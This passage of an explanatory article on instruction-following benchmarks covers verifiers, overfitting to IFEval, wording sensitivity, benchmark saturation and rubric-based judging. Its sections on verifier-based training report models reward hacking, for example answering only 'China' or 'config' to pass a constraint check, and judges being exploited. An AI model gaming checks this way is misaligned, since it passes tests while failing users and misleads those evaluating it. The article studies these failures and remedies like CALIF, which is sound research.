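| Prompt-level, loose | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction-level, loose | 4/4 | 3/4 |

B passes one more constraint under loose scoring because its last line is the unwanted fourth care tip. Removing that line leaves three tips, so the verifier accepts the list, although the user would still receive four.

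The adjectives are harder to check. IFEval has no such constraint, and a program can't count adjectives just by matching text. It would need a part-of-speech tagger, software that labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Taggers make mistakes, and people disagree about what counts as an adjective. B's opening has seven by the usual count, but eight in some school grammars, which count "your" as a possessive adjective. A tagger might also mistake the verb form "drumming" for an adjective.

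B would still fail, since seven and eight are both wrong counts. But A has exactly five adjectives in each paragraph, so one mislabeled word would be enough to fail it. If the tagger counted 95% of paragraphs correctly, it would wrongly fail about 14% of correct three-paragraph answers.

Even simple verifiers depend on choices such as how to define a word. A program that splits text at spaces counts "well-behaved" as one word, while a user might count two. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that programs can check very few instructions with complete certainty.

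### IFBench and the evidence of overfitting

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models were overfitting, which means learning the particular examples in a test but not the general skill. Developers could easily cause this, because IFEval's 25 constraint types are public and a program can generate any number of practice prompts from them. Nvidia, for example, reported training its Nemotron-4 340B model on synthetic requests combined with IFEval's constraint types.

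Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, a suite of 300 prompts with 58 new constraints. They collected some constraints from people who use language models and wrote others themselves to test basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only those that a program could check. Examples include writing two statements for every question, making every Nth word French, and using only words whose lengths are prime numbers.

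Most of the constraints are attached to real requests from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The team used unreleased WildChat prompts so that no model could have trained on them, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. Eleven of the 58 constraints are complete tasks in themselves, such as listing the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order. A few others closely resemble IFEval's, including one that requires the model to choose from a list of options.

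Models did much worse on the new suite. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, both scored below 50%. The table shows three small models before and after Pyatkin and colleagues trained them with verifiers, rewarding them for each constraint they met. The training used IFEval's constraint types and 29 new types not in IFBench.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (after preference training) | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.2 → 44.6 |
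| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 |

The gaps of 43 to 56 points before training don't prove overfitting, because IFBench is also harder. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging constraints, such as writing only words of prime length, which would be difficult for anyone. Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting.

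In one experiment, Tulu 3 was trained on 29 new instruction types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. Adding IFEval's types mainly improved IFEval scores, which were highest when the training included all 25. IFBench scores depended much less on how many of them were included.

Another experiment kept the types of constraint the same and changed only the numbers. For sentence limits, the model was trained on limits between 20 and 40 and tested on limits between 1 and 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test range. A general ability to keep to a sentence limit should not depend on the numbers used in training. Training on a wider range that included the test numbers worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

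These results show that a model can overfit both the types of constraint and the numbers in them. They don't show how much of any commercial model's gap comes from overfitting and how much from harder constraints. The training also raised IFBench scores by 15 to 28 points, although none of the models had practiced IFBench's constraints, so some of the skill carries over to unfamiliar constraints.

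A 2026 comparison also fits the overfitting explanation. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* reports that the company's own model scores 82.3% on IFEval and InternVL 3.5 4B scores 35.4%, but that the two are almost level on IFBench, at 25.8% and 24.5%. If the 47-point gap on IFEval reflected a general ability to follow constraints, some of it should appear on IFBench too. The most likely explanation is that Liquid AI's model was trained much more on the kinds of constraint IFEval uses, though the models differ in other ways.

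### Scores in late 2026

IFEval no longer separates the best models. In November 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects published results, listed a top score of 96.8%, and 96.7% for Liquid AI's LFM3, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 95.9% in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. If Liquid AI again averaged the four accuracies, its figure isn't fully comparable with GPT-5's, which is strict prompt-level accuracy. But when a model this small can reach about 97%, the score is a poor guide to which of two large models follows instructions better.

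IFBench scores have also risen well above the 2025 results. In late November 2026, the *IFBench Benchmark* results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3% and two other models tied at 82.9%. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company gives each model 294 questions five times and reports loose prompt-level accuracy. A developer that reports strict accuracy would therefore get a somewhat lower score from the same answers.

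### Did IFBench saturate?

A test is saturated when the best models score too close together for it to tell them apart. Ai2 (2026), the nonprofit research institute behind IFBench, wrote on 11 May 2026 that the test had not saturated. But on 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it "due to saturation" from its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score.

The disagreement is surprising because Ai2's article relied on an interview with Declan Jackson, who works at Artificial Analysis. Jackson said that most tests in the index saturate within about six months, but that new frontier models still didn't always do well on IFBench. He attributed this to developers putting more effort into coding and tool use, which do little to improve instruction following, and to IFBench covering too many kinds of constraint for one targeted training method to solve.

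Both conclusions are defensible because they concern different parts of the scale. Ai2 looked at the whole range of leading models, whose scores ran from about 54% to 83%. That spread still separates many models, and the best still failed about one prompt in six. Artificial Analysis wanted a test that distinguishes frontier models from one another, and said IFBench no longer did so well enough.

Its announcement gives no figures, but in the November scores, first place leads the two models tied behind it by 0.4 points, or about one question. With 294 questions, a score of 83% has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so IFBench can't rank those three, though it can easily distinguish any of them from a model at 55%. "Saturated" is a fair description of the very top of the ranking but too strong for the leading models as a whole. The June update also shifted the index toward longer tasks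 that models carry out as agents, which left less reason to keep a test of single answers.

The best IFBench score barely rose between May and November, from 82.9% to 83.3%, although Artificial Analysis says it still runs the test on new releases. Perhaps developers aren't working on it, as Jackson suggested. Some of the prompts that models still fail may also be ambiguous or have faulty verifiers, in which case the highest achievable score is below 100%. Someone would have to read the failed answers to find out.

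Ambiguous wording is a particular risk when a constraint depends on grammar. IFBench requires some answers to start with a verb and others to contain a minimum number of pronouns or different people's names. A verifier that looked up the first word of an answer in a word list could not distinguish "Water your dog twice a day", which starts with a verb, from "Water matters to dogs", which starts with a noun.

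### Small changes to the prompt

A high score on a fixed suite shows that a model can meet a constraint in one prompt, but users phrase requests in many ways. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, therefore tested whether models still comply when the prompt changes slightly.

In a first experiment, the researchers took 48 IFEval prompts with word limits and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10. They tested the small model Qwen3-8B on "at least", "at most" and "around" versions of each, 10,944 prompts in all. Changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610" made many answers fail. The new limit should have been slightly easier to meet, since any answer within 600 words is also within 610.

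For the main test, IFEval++, a language model wrote nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. The researchers call these "cousin prompts". There are three of each kind:

- A rephrased prompt asks for the same thing in different words.
- A prompt with a distractor has an extra, compatible constraint that doesn't count toward the score.
- A reconfigured prompt changes the constraint slightly, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450", or keeps the constraint and changes the task.

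A second model, given the verifiers' code, checked each new prompt for errors. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed examples. It also flagged some of IFEval's own prompts, many of which were flawed or ambiguous, and the researchers corrected them before the experiment.

The score, reliable@k, gives credit for a group of $k$ related prompts only if the model passes all of them:

$$\text{reliable@}k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all } k \text{ answers pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

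Suppose a group starts with the prompt "Describe dogs in exactly three paragraphs". One cousin prompt asks for "exactly three paragraphs describing dogs", another also asks the model to avoid the word "pet", and a third asks for four paragraphs. If a model passes the first three prompts but writes five paragraphs for the last, it gets 0 for the group. The model's overall score is the average over all groups.

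Two models with the same ordinary accuracy can therefore have very different reliability. Here are invented results for four groups of four prompts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Accuracy over all 16 prompts | reliable@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Model S | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0% |

Model R can't do one kind of task at all but is dependable on the rest. Model S occasionally fails at every kind, so a user who needs the same kind of output every day would be better off with R, unless they need the kind R can't produce.

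The researchers tested 46 models on groups of ten prompts, each made up of an original and its nine cousin prompts. GPT-5 did best, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on reliable@10. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. The rankings also changed, with Google's Gemma 3 27B rising from 17th of the 26 open models on ordinary accuracy to seventh on reliable@10.

Much of the fall comes from the stricter scoring rather than the new wording. If a model had a 95.9% chance of passing each of ten prompts independently, it would pass all ten only $0.959^{10} \approx 66\%$ of the time. GPT-5's score is higher, at 78.4%, because its failures tend to occur in the same groups, as R's do. The result means that GPT-5 fails at least one of ten similar prompts in about one group in five, not that rewording makes it fail 18% more often.

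Rephrasing prompts lowered performance less than the other changes. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrased versions in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% for reconfigured prompts, which ask for something slightly different, and 86.5% for prompts with distractors, which add another demand. The rephrasing results suggest that GPT-5 hasn't simply memorized the wording of IFEval's prompts.

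Developers can also train for this score. Training Qwen2.5 7B on additional cousins of IFEval's prompts steadily raised its reliable@10, while training it on general instructions slightly lowered the score. A high score on IFEval++ could therefore also come from practice on the same kinds of prompt.

### The same constraint in different words

IFEval++ changes several things at once, including the numbers in some constraints. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (October 2026), Zhan, Hu and colleagues changed only the constraint's wording. They wrote 100 short factual requests and asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered every version three times, and a program counted the words in the whole output. The table gives the average compliance of 11 models, where $N$ is the required number of words.

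| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly $N$ words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly $N$ words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly $N$ words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than $N$ words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than $N$ words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than $N$." | 28.9% |

All six sentences state the same requirement, yet compliance ranges from 29% to 50%. A later round tested other wordings, including "Use no word count except $N$", for which compliance was 18.7%.

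Negative wording doesn't fully explain the differences, because "Do not fail to answer" worked as well as the plain version. In a separate comparison of nine models, Zhan and colleagues tried two other positively worded versions. A longer sentence lowered compliance from 54.9% to 48.2%. Moving the number to the end, as in "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly $N$", lowered it to 36.7%. This last result is more worrying than the one for "Use no word count except $N$", because people might write an instruction with the number at the end.

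The models' ranking also changed under "Use no word count except $N$". Compared with the plain wording, 24.1% of model pairs switched order, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth. Some pairs would switch even in a repeat of the test with the same wording, because each model gave only 300 answers per version. Zhan and colleagues ran the plain wording twice and got nearly the same average compliance, 49.5% and 49.2%. Comparing the rankings from those two runs would show how many switches to expect by chance.

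Confusing English is probably not the main cause. Five people read the instructions, and at least 90% of their judgments about each version in the table were that it required exactly $N$ words. They were unanimous about both the plain version and "Your answer should have no length other than $N$ words", but the models' compliance rate was 12.2 points lower for the second.

Wording affected other constraints too, though not always in the same direction:

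| Constraint (six models) | Positive wording | "Do not" wording | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Write 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Give only valid JSON with set fields | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

In the keyword test, most failures under the "avoid" wording were answers that left the keyword out. The models may have treated "avoid" as applying to the keyword itself. The result for JSON, a data format that other programs can read, shows that "avoid" does not always make models less compliant.

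Zhan and colleagues limited answers to 120 tokens and turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A model that can draft an answer and count its words first should do better than these low scores, so the results apply best to quick replies. The researchers also excluded two Gemini models from the main comparison because technical problems with the saved outputs appeared to keep their scores near zero.

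A score on a fixed suite therefore partly reflects the phrasing the designers happened to choose. Zhou and colleagues varied the phrasing between IFEval's prompts, which reduces the effect on the average score, but each prompt still appears in only one form. Zhan and colleagues recommend testing several wordings and reporting the average, the worst result and any change in the ranking.

### What verifiers do well

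A verifier's main advantage is that it gives the same result every time it checks the same text, and none of these problems affects that. A model judge's preference can change when the order of the answers is reversed, as the tests of position bias showed. The model being tested may still write a different answer on each run, so Artificial Analysis asks every IFBench question five times.

Verifiers also cost almost nothing to run once someone has written the code, so nearly all the expense is in generating the answers. Artificial Analysis lists a cost of $0.00 per IFBench question for the cheapest models, rounded to the nearest cent. IFEval++ needs ten times as many answers as IFEval, but no additional judges.

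Because the scores are absolute, results from different years are comparable. GPT-4 fully complied with 416 of IFEval's 541 prompts in 2023, and GPT-5's 95.9% corresponds to about 519. Both models answered the same prompts under the same rules, except for the few prompts that the later researchers corrected.

Each constraint has its own verifier, so developers can also see which ones a model failed. Before Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tulu 3 with verifiers, it met 94% of IFEval's format constraints but only 69% of its length constraints. On IFBench, it met 7% of the constraints on word choice, such as never starting two consecutive words with the same letter. After the training, it met 48% of them.

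The same programs can also be useful when a model answers real requests. Software can generate several answers, check each one and send the user one that passes. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Qwen3-4B with three attempts per prompt beat the reliable@10 score of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model that had only one attempt. This method works only for constraints that a program can check, and a poor answer that meets them will still pass.

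## Answers that pass every check but serve the user badly

Suppose someone asks for a description of dogs that uses no word more than five times. The one-word answer "Dogs" meets that constraint, so it passes the verifier, but it describes nothing. To find out how much this matters in practice, Yoon and colleagues scored the same IFBench answers separately for compliance and response quality.

### The same answers, scored twice

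Yoon and colleagues measured compliance by running the usual verifiers on each answer. To measure response quality, they showed three model judges the request and the answer, but not the constraint, had each judge rate the answer from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings.

This design can help explain why evaluations disagree. It keeps the prompts and answers the same, so any disagreement must come from the scoring. When Arena and IFEval rank two models differently, the cause could be the prompts, the voters or what each test rewards.

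Among the frontier models in the study, those with higher compliance tended to have lower response quality, so ranking them by compliance would put many of them in roughly the reverse of their order by quality.

Yoon and colleagues also compared answers to the same requests with and without the added constraint. In one case, the judges' average rating of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer fell from 9.33 without the constraint to 2.00 with it. The constrained answer still earned full credit on IFBench because it passed the verifier.

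### When the verifier becomes the training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised Tulu 3's IFBench score. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, verifiers score them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score doesn't reward the model for continuing to answer the request well, so the model may learn reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

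Yoon and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models this way, on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. They trained each Qwen3 model with and without a reasoning step, for five model settings in all. On IFBench, average compliance rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average quality, rated this time by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Publicly released versions of OLMo 3 from before and after such training showed the same pattern.

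In one of the study's examples, the prompt asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, the model defined all four but left out the symbols, so it failed the check. After training, it wrote only the four names with the symbols in front of them. This answer passed the check, but the quality rating fell from 5 to 1.

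The other prompt asks what a piece of Python code does and forbids using any word more than five times. The original model explained the code in three sentences, passed the verifier and got a 7 for quality. After training, the model answered only "config", which also passed but got a 1 for quality.

A short answer is often the safest way to meet a constraint. If every word had a 1% chance of breaking the constraint, a 300-word answer would pass about 5% of the time and a 20-word answer about 82%. The average answer from the smallest Qwen3 model, without reasoning, fell from 485 tokens to 152. Constraints on word choice produced the largest gains in compliance and the largest losses in quality across the five settings.

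In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) at AI21 Labs report an even sharper collapse in a different model. After they trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain, the training set released with IFBench, its median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–1912 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received the full reward.

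### The term that the verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what is missing from the reward. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$P(y \mid x, c) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\; P(c \mid x, y)}{P(c \mid x)}$$

The left side is the probability of the answer given the whole prompt. On the right, $P(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the answer meets the constraint. A verifier checks this and returns yes or no. The denominator is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer is best.

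The verifier's reward omits the remaining term, $P(y \mid x)$, which is the probability of the answer given the request alone. The answer "Dogs" scores perfectly on the constraint term, but a model asked only to describe dogs would hardly ever reply with one word, so $P(y \mid x)$ is tiny.

Yoon and colleagues tried a fix in which a frozen copy of the original model estimates this probability, and a higher estimate earns a larger bonus. When they trained the smallest Qwen3 model this way, it learned to write long, repetitive text in which each word was easy to predict. Quality fell even further than with the verifier alone.

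Their method, CALIF, therefore gives a fixed bonus for any answer within a normal range of probability:

$$r = r_{\text{verifier}} + \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if } r_{\text{verifier}} > 0 \text{ and } L \le \ell(y; x) \le U \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell(y; x)$ is the average log-probability per token that the frozen model assigns to the answer when it is given only the request. The answers that the original model generated before training to the full prompt set the lower limit $L$, and those it generated to the request without the constraint set the upper limit $U$. An answer like "config" falls below the range, and endless repetition falls above it.

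The table shows IFBench results for the smallest Qwen3 model, without reasoning.

| Training | Compliance | Quality | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier reward only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier plus a bonus that grows with probability | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
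| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

CALIF kept quality at its original level, but compliance rose by less than 7 points instead of 19. Some of those 19 points came from answers like "config", so the difference overstates what was lost. When Yoon and colleagues instead used the standard training penalty for drifting from the model's original behavior, and made it strong enough to preserve quality, compliance rose by less than one point.

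The missing term does not measure quality. CALIF would still reward a false or dull answer if the original model would typically give it. The method mainly stops training from making answers worse.

### Whether the gains carry over

If training on verifiers taught models to follow instructions in general, their scores should also rise on other tests. Yoon and colleagues used AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, three suites that score answers against lists of requirements, including some that no simple program can check. Here are some of the results for Tulu 3 8B:

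| Measure | Before training | Verifier reward only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF: answers that meet every requirement | 27.7% | 28.4% | 32.9% |
| FollowBench: answers that meet every constraint | 65.3% | 58.9% | 67.9% |
| ComplexBench: usefulness and factual accuracy | 58.9% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| ComplexBench: format | 51.4% | 55.4% | 55.1% |

Training with only the verifier reward most clearly improved format, the measure closest to the training constraints, but usefulness and accuracy fell by almost 9 points.

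Across nine measures and five model settings, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the verifier reward alone did so in 14. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these counts suggest, since several measures come from the same answers and some differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. However, Qwen3 4B with reasoning improved on most measures under the verifier reward alone, perhaps because it could work out how to meet a constraint before starting its answer.

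Goldstein and colleagues found the same lack of transfer. Training on IFTrain raised their model's IFBench score from 27.0% to 43.0%, but its scores on two other tests of instruction following fell slightly, from 39.2% to 37.4% on AdvancedIF and from 32.4% to 31.6% on ComplexBench.

They also built their own training set, in which most of the reward depends on whether each section of a document contains the content the prompt asked for. Answers stayed long, but scores on the two outside suites and on IFBench all rose by less than a point. This training therefore avoided the damage but didn't teach the model much about IFBench's kind of constraint.

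### Earlier remedies

Pyatkin and colleagues had already noticed the trade-off between passing checks and serving the user in 2025. They removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate answers from before and after verifier training. It rated the original model's answers higher on both IFEval and IFBench. In an extreme case, a model asked to solve a flower shop's pricing problem and include a list of keywords just repeated the keywords in bold over and over.

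The Tulu model also became worse at ordinary requests. Its score on AlpacaEval, which doesn't add artificial constraints to its prompts, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The AlpacaEval judge tends to favor long answers, which may explain part of that fall.

To fix this, they added a reward model like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. An answer that earned any reward from the verifiers gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. This brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6. But the IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 for verifier training alone and about 25 before training. The IFEval score dropped less, to 86.1 instead of 92.2.

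Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, used a model to judge whether each answer did what the user wanted, and gave no reward to answers that didn't. To measure reward hacking, they wrote trap prompts that invite a shortcut. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, and a model falls into the trap if it returns the literal word "title" in brackets. The judge's check lowered the share of traps the model fell into from 14.53% to 7.60%. With the full method, Qwen2.5 32B still improved on IFEval, from 79.5% to 87.4%.

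Model judges also cause problems. In the experiments in *Precision over Diversity* (2026), models trained only on constraints that programs can check did better than models trained on a mixture that included judged constraints. The judge accepted too many bad answers, and the models learned to exploit that. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a related failure in medicine and science, where even strong judges using a rubric can favor answers that judges without one rate as worse overall. So the problem comes from training hard on any incomplete or unreliable measure, whether a program or a model does the checking.

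### How well the argument holds up

Model judges produced all the quality ratings in the October 2026 study, using a flawed prompt. It lists depth and creativity among the criteria, which favors long answers. It also includes an instruction to consider the "specified constraints", although the judge can't see any. Using three judges for the frontier models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but all three used the same prompt.

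The exact size of the fall, from 4.51 to 2.96, therefore means little. The fall itself is much harder to dismiss, because readers can see without a judge that "config" doesn't explain a function, and neither the drop in answer length nor the results on the three rubric suites depend on this judge prompt.

Unnatural constraints are a more serious problem. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints may seem contrived. One requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, which would spoil almost any summary of an article. Three of the 58 tell the model to copy some text instead of answering the request. An answer that follows one of these must look terrible to a judge who sees the request without the constraint.

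This weakens the comparison with and without the constraint, because some of the lost quality may be unavoidable when following the prompt. The DeepSeek example still shows that an answer can get full marks from a verifier and very low ones from judges, but not that the model could have written a better answer within the rules.

The copying constraints alone can't explain the effect of training, however. If they made up 3/58 of the prompts and each lowered quality by 7 points, average quality would fall by only about 0.4 points, but it fell by 1.55.

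The prompts that a model passed both before and after verifier training provide better evidence. Quality fell by 1.26 points on these, even though the original answers showed that the model could comply and do better. On prompts where the model went from failing to passing, quality fell by 2.05 points with the verifier reward alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. These two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because CALIF turned fewer failures into passes, and those were probably the easier ones. Some of the hardest constraints may require a worse answer.

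Ordinary constraints can also interfere with a task. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* tested this with math, question-answering and coding problems that a model had already solved. The researchers turned features of each correct solution, such as its length or method, into five constraints and gave the model the problem again with those constraints. Each problem was still solvable, because the model's earlier solution met them all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of the problems again, and many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%.

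Some of that loss would occur even without the constraints, because a model that solves a problem once may fail on a second try. The researchers also reworded the math problems to match the length of the versions with constraints. Six models solved about 93% to 98% of the reworded problems, compared with 87% to 91% of those with constraints. For math, then, the constraints themselves lowered each model's score by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points.

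*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that a single formatting instruction similarly lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test by 6–10%. For a DeepSeek model, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. These experiments support the claim that constraints can make answers worse, but they don't show that the effect is largest in the models that comply best.

The pattern among frontier models is the weakest part of the argument. A correlation across so few models could easily arise by chance or from another difference between them, such as answer length. The models also aren't independent. In May 2026, Ai2 reported that IFBench scores cluster by developer, with two Grok models at 81% to 83% and three Claude models at 54% to 59%, so the apparent trade-off might reflect the habits of a few companies. There is good evidence that training on verifiers alone harms small models, but it is still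 unclear whether better compliance lowers quality in the best models.

### Opposite rankings from the same answers

Yoon and colleagues also ran a pairwise comparison on answers to a fixed test suite, IFBench. GPT-5.6 Sol compared answers from models trained with CALIF to answers from models trained on the verifier reward alone, judging each pair in both orders, for all 300 prompts and all five model settings. The CALIF models won 1,065 comparisons, lost 222 and tied 213, a win rate of 78.1% with ties counted as half a win.

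The verifiers and the judge ranked the same models in opposite orders. For the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning, the version trained on the verifier reward alone had 41.4% compliance, almost 13 points more than the CALIF version. However, the judge preferred the CALIF version, with a win rate of 82%. A developer could honestly report either version as the better model. The two rankings probably differ less for most rival models, since few developers train a model on verifier rewards alone.

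## Fixed suites marked against rubrics, and how accurate the markers are

A verifier can pass the one-word answer "Dogs", but a person or a model judge using a rubric can also check whether the answer describes dogs. Suites that use rubrics can therefore test many more kinds of requirement than IFEval and IFBench, but any mistakes the judge makes affect the scores.

### Turning an instruction into questions

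*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions for a judge. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions. The first is whether the text includes hotel reviews at all. Another is whether each review is one sentence long, so a single longer review makes the answer no.

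The score, called the "decomposed requirements following ratio" (DRFR), is the share of all questions answered yes. It is calculated the same way as IFEval's instruction-level accuracy, but uses a judge's marks instead of a verifier's.

People seem to agree more when they mark answers with separate questions than with one overall grade. Three experts marked five models' answers to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall grade from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. Qin and colleagues used each set of marks to decide which of two answers was better, and measured the experts' agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.28 with the grades and 0.53 with the questions. The experts always gave the grades first, so they knew the answers better by the time they reached the questions, which may explain part of the gain.

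Even 0.53 is only moderate agreement, and some questions are hard to answer consistently. For example, markers have to judge whether a questionnaire meant to help hotel guests write reviews is "helpful", and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people will struggle to agree on what that word means.

### Who writes the requirements

A subject expert wrote each of InFoBench's harder instructions and its questions, and a second expert checked them. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of 1,645 prompts from Meta. Each prompt's writer also wrote its rubric, which can have up to 20 criteria. The writer knows what the prompt was meant to ask for, which the InstructGPT labelers had to guess. But the suite includes only prompts on which a model had failed, so scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary requests.

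*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) relies more on language models. For many of the suite's 820 instructions, a model such as GPT-4 suggested constraints, and people selected and corrected them. The judge, also GPT-4, receives the original instruction and a series of versions, each with one more constraint. It has to identify the added constraints itself before marking the response against them.

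Writing a whole rubric automatically is harder. He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of expert rubrics, then compared its criteria with those of experts on new prompts. Precision is the share of the model's criteria that the experts also wrote, and recall is the share of the experts' criteria that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

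Training raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.79. The trained model still left out criteria or added ones the experts had not written, though some of its additions may have been sensible.

### Requirements that depend on one another

FollowBench adds constraints one at a time. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990, and so on up to five constraints. At each level, Jiang and colleagues report a hard and a soft satisfaction rate, which correspond to IFEval's prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. GPT-4 scored 84.7% on both with one constraint. With five, its hard rate was 61.9% and its soft rate 72.3%.

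A third score is the number of levels a model passes in a row, starting from the first. For $g$ original instructions, where $S_i^n$ is 1 if the answer at level $n$ meets all its constraints,

$$\text{CSL} = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\max_{l}\left(l\prod_{n=1}^{l}S_i^n\right)$$

A model that passes levels 1, 2 and 4 but fails level 3 gets 2. GPT-4 averaged 3.3 levels and GPT-3.5 averaged 2.9.

GPT-4's failures were too irregular for its score of 3.3 to be read as the number of constraints it could handle. After failing at one level, it also failed at the harder levels only 42% of the time. A single unlucky answer or wrong mark by the judge at level 1 reduces the score for the whole series to 0.

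In other prompts, one requirement makes sense only if the model has met an earlier one. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) built ComplexBench around such prompts in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*. In one, the model must describe a painting in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise, so it should describe the *Mona Lisa* in Chinese.

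If a model fails a question, ComplexBench also fails every question that depends on it. Let $r_q$ be the judge's mark for question $q$, and $\text{Dep}(q)$ the set of questions that $q$ depends on. The final mark is

$$r'_q = r_q\prod_{p \in \text{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

Suppose the rubric for the *Mona Lisa* has three questions: whether the model followed the right branch, whether the description is under 100 words, and whether it names the painter. A short English description that names Leonardo would get two marks out of three if each question were marked independently. Under the dependency rule it gets none, because the last two questions apply only to the Chinese description the model should have written.

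The overall score is again the share of questions answered yes. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 0.88 on prompts that simply listed constraints and 0.63 on the most deeply nested ones. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, because a model that makes an early mistake also loses the later marks.

To test the dependency rule, Wen and colleagues asked people to choose the better answer in each of 500 pairs. The compliance scores matched people's choices 61.4% of the time with the rule and 57.4% without it, which modestly supports the rule. Even with the rule, these detailed scores often failed to predict which answer people considered better.

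### Whether one failure fails the answer

An answer earns credit on AdvancedIF only if it meets every criterion in its rubric. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single-turn prompts, which have about 7.4 criteria each. If the criteria were independent and equally difficult, GPT-5 would have met about 98% of them, since $0.981^{7.4} \approx 0.87$. A developer could therefore describe the same answers as 87% compliant by counting prompts or 98% compliant by counting criteria.

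An all-or-nothing score is more relevant when a program will process the output, because one missing field may stop the program from working. But the score is very sensitive to marking errors. A judge that wrongly rejected 2% of satisfied criteria would fail about 13% of perfect answers with seven criteria, which matches GPT-5's total failure rate. Wrongly accepting unmet criteria raises the score, so the two kinds of error may partly cancel out.

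How rubric marks are combined also matters in training. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick with rubric marks as the reward. Its score on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1% when the model was rewarded only for meeting every criterion, but only to 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. AdvancedIF also gives credit only when every criterion is met, so it may favor the first kind of reward.

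*CFBench* (2024) offers a compromise that ranks requirements by importance. An answer must meet all the primary requirements. It then gets

$$\text{score} = 0.5 + 0.5A$$

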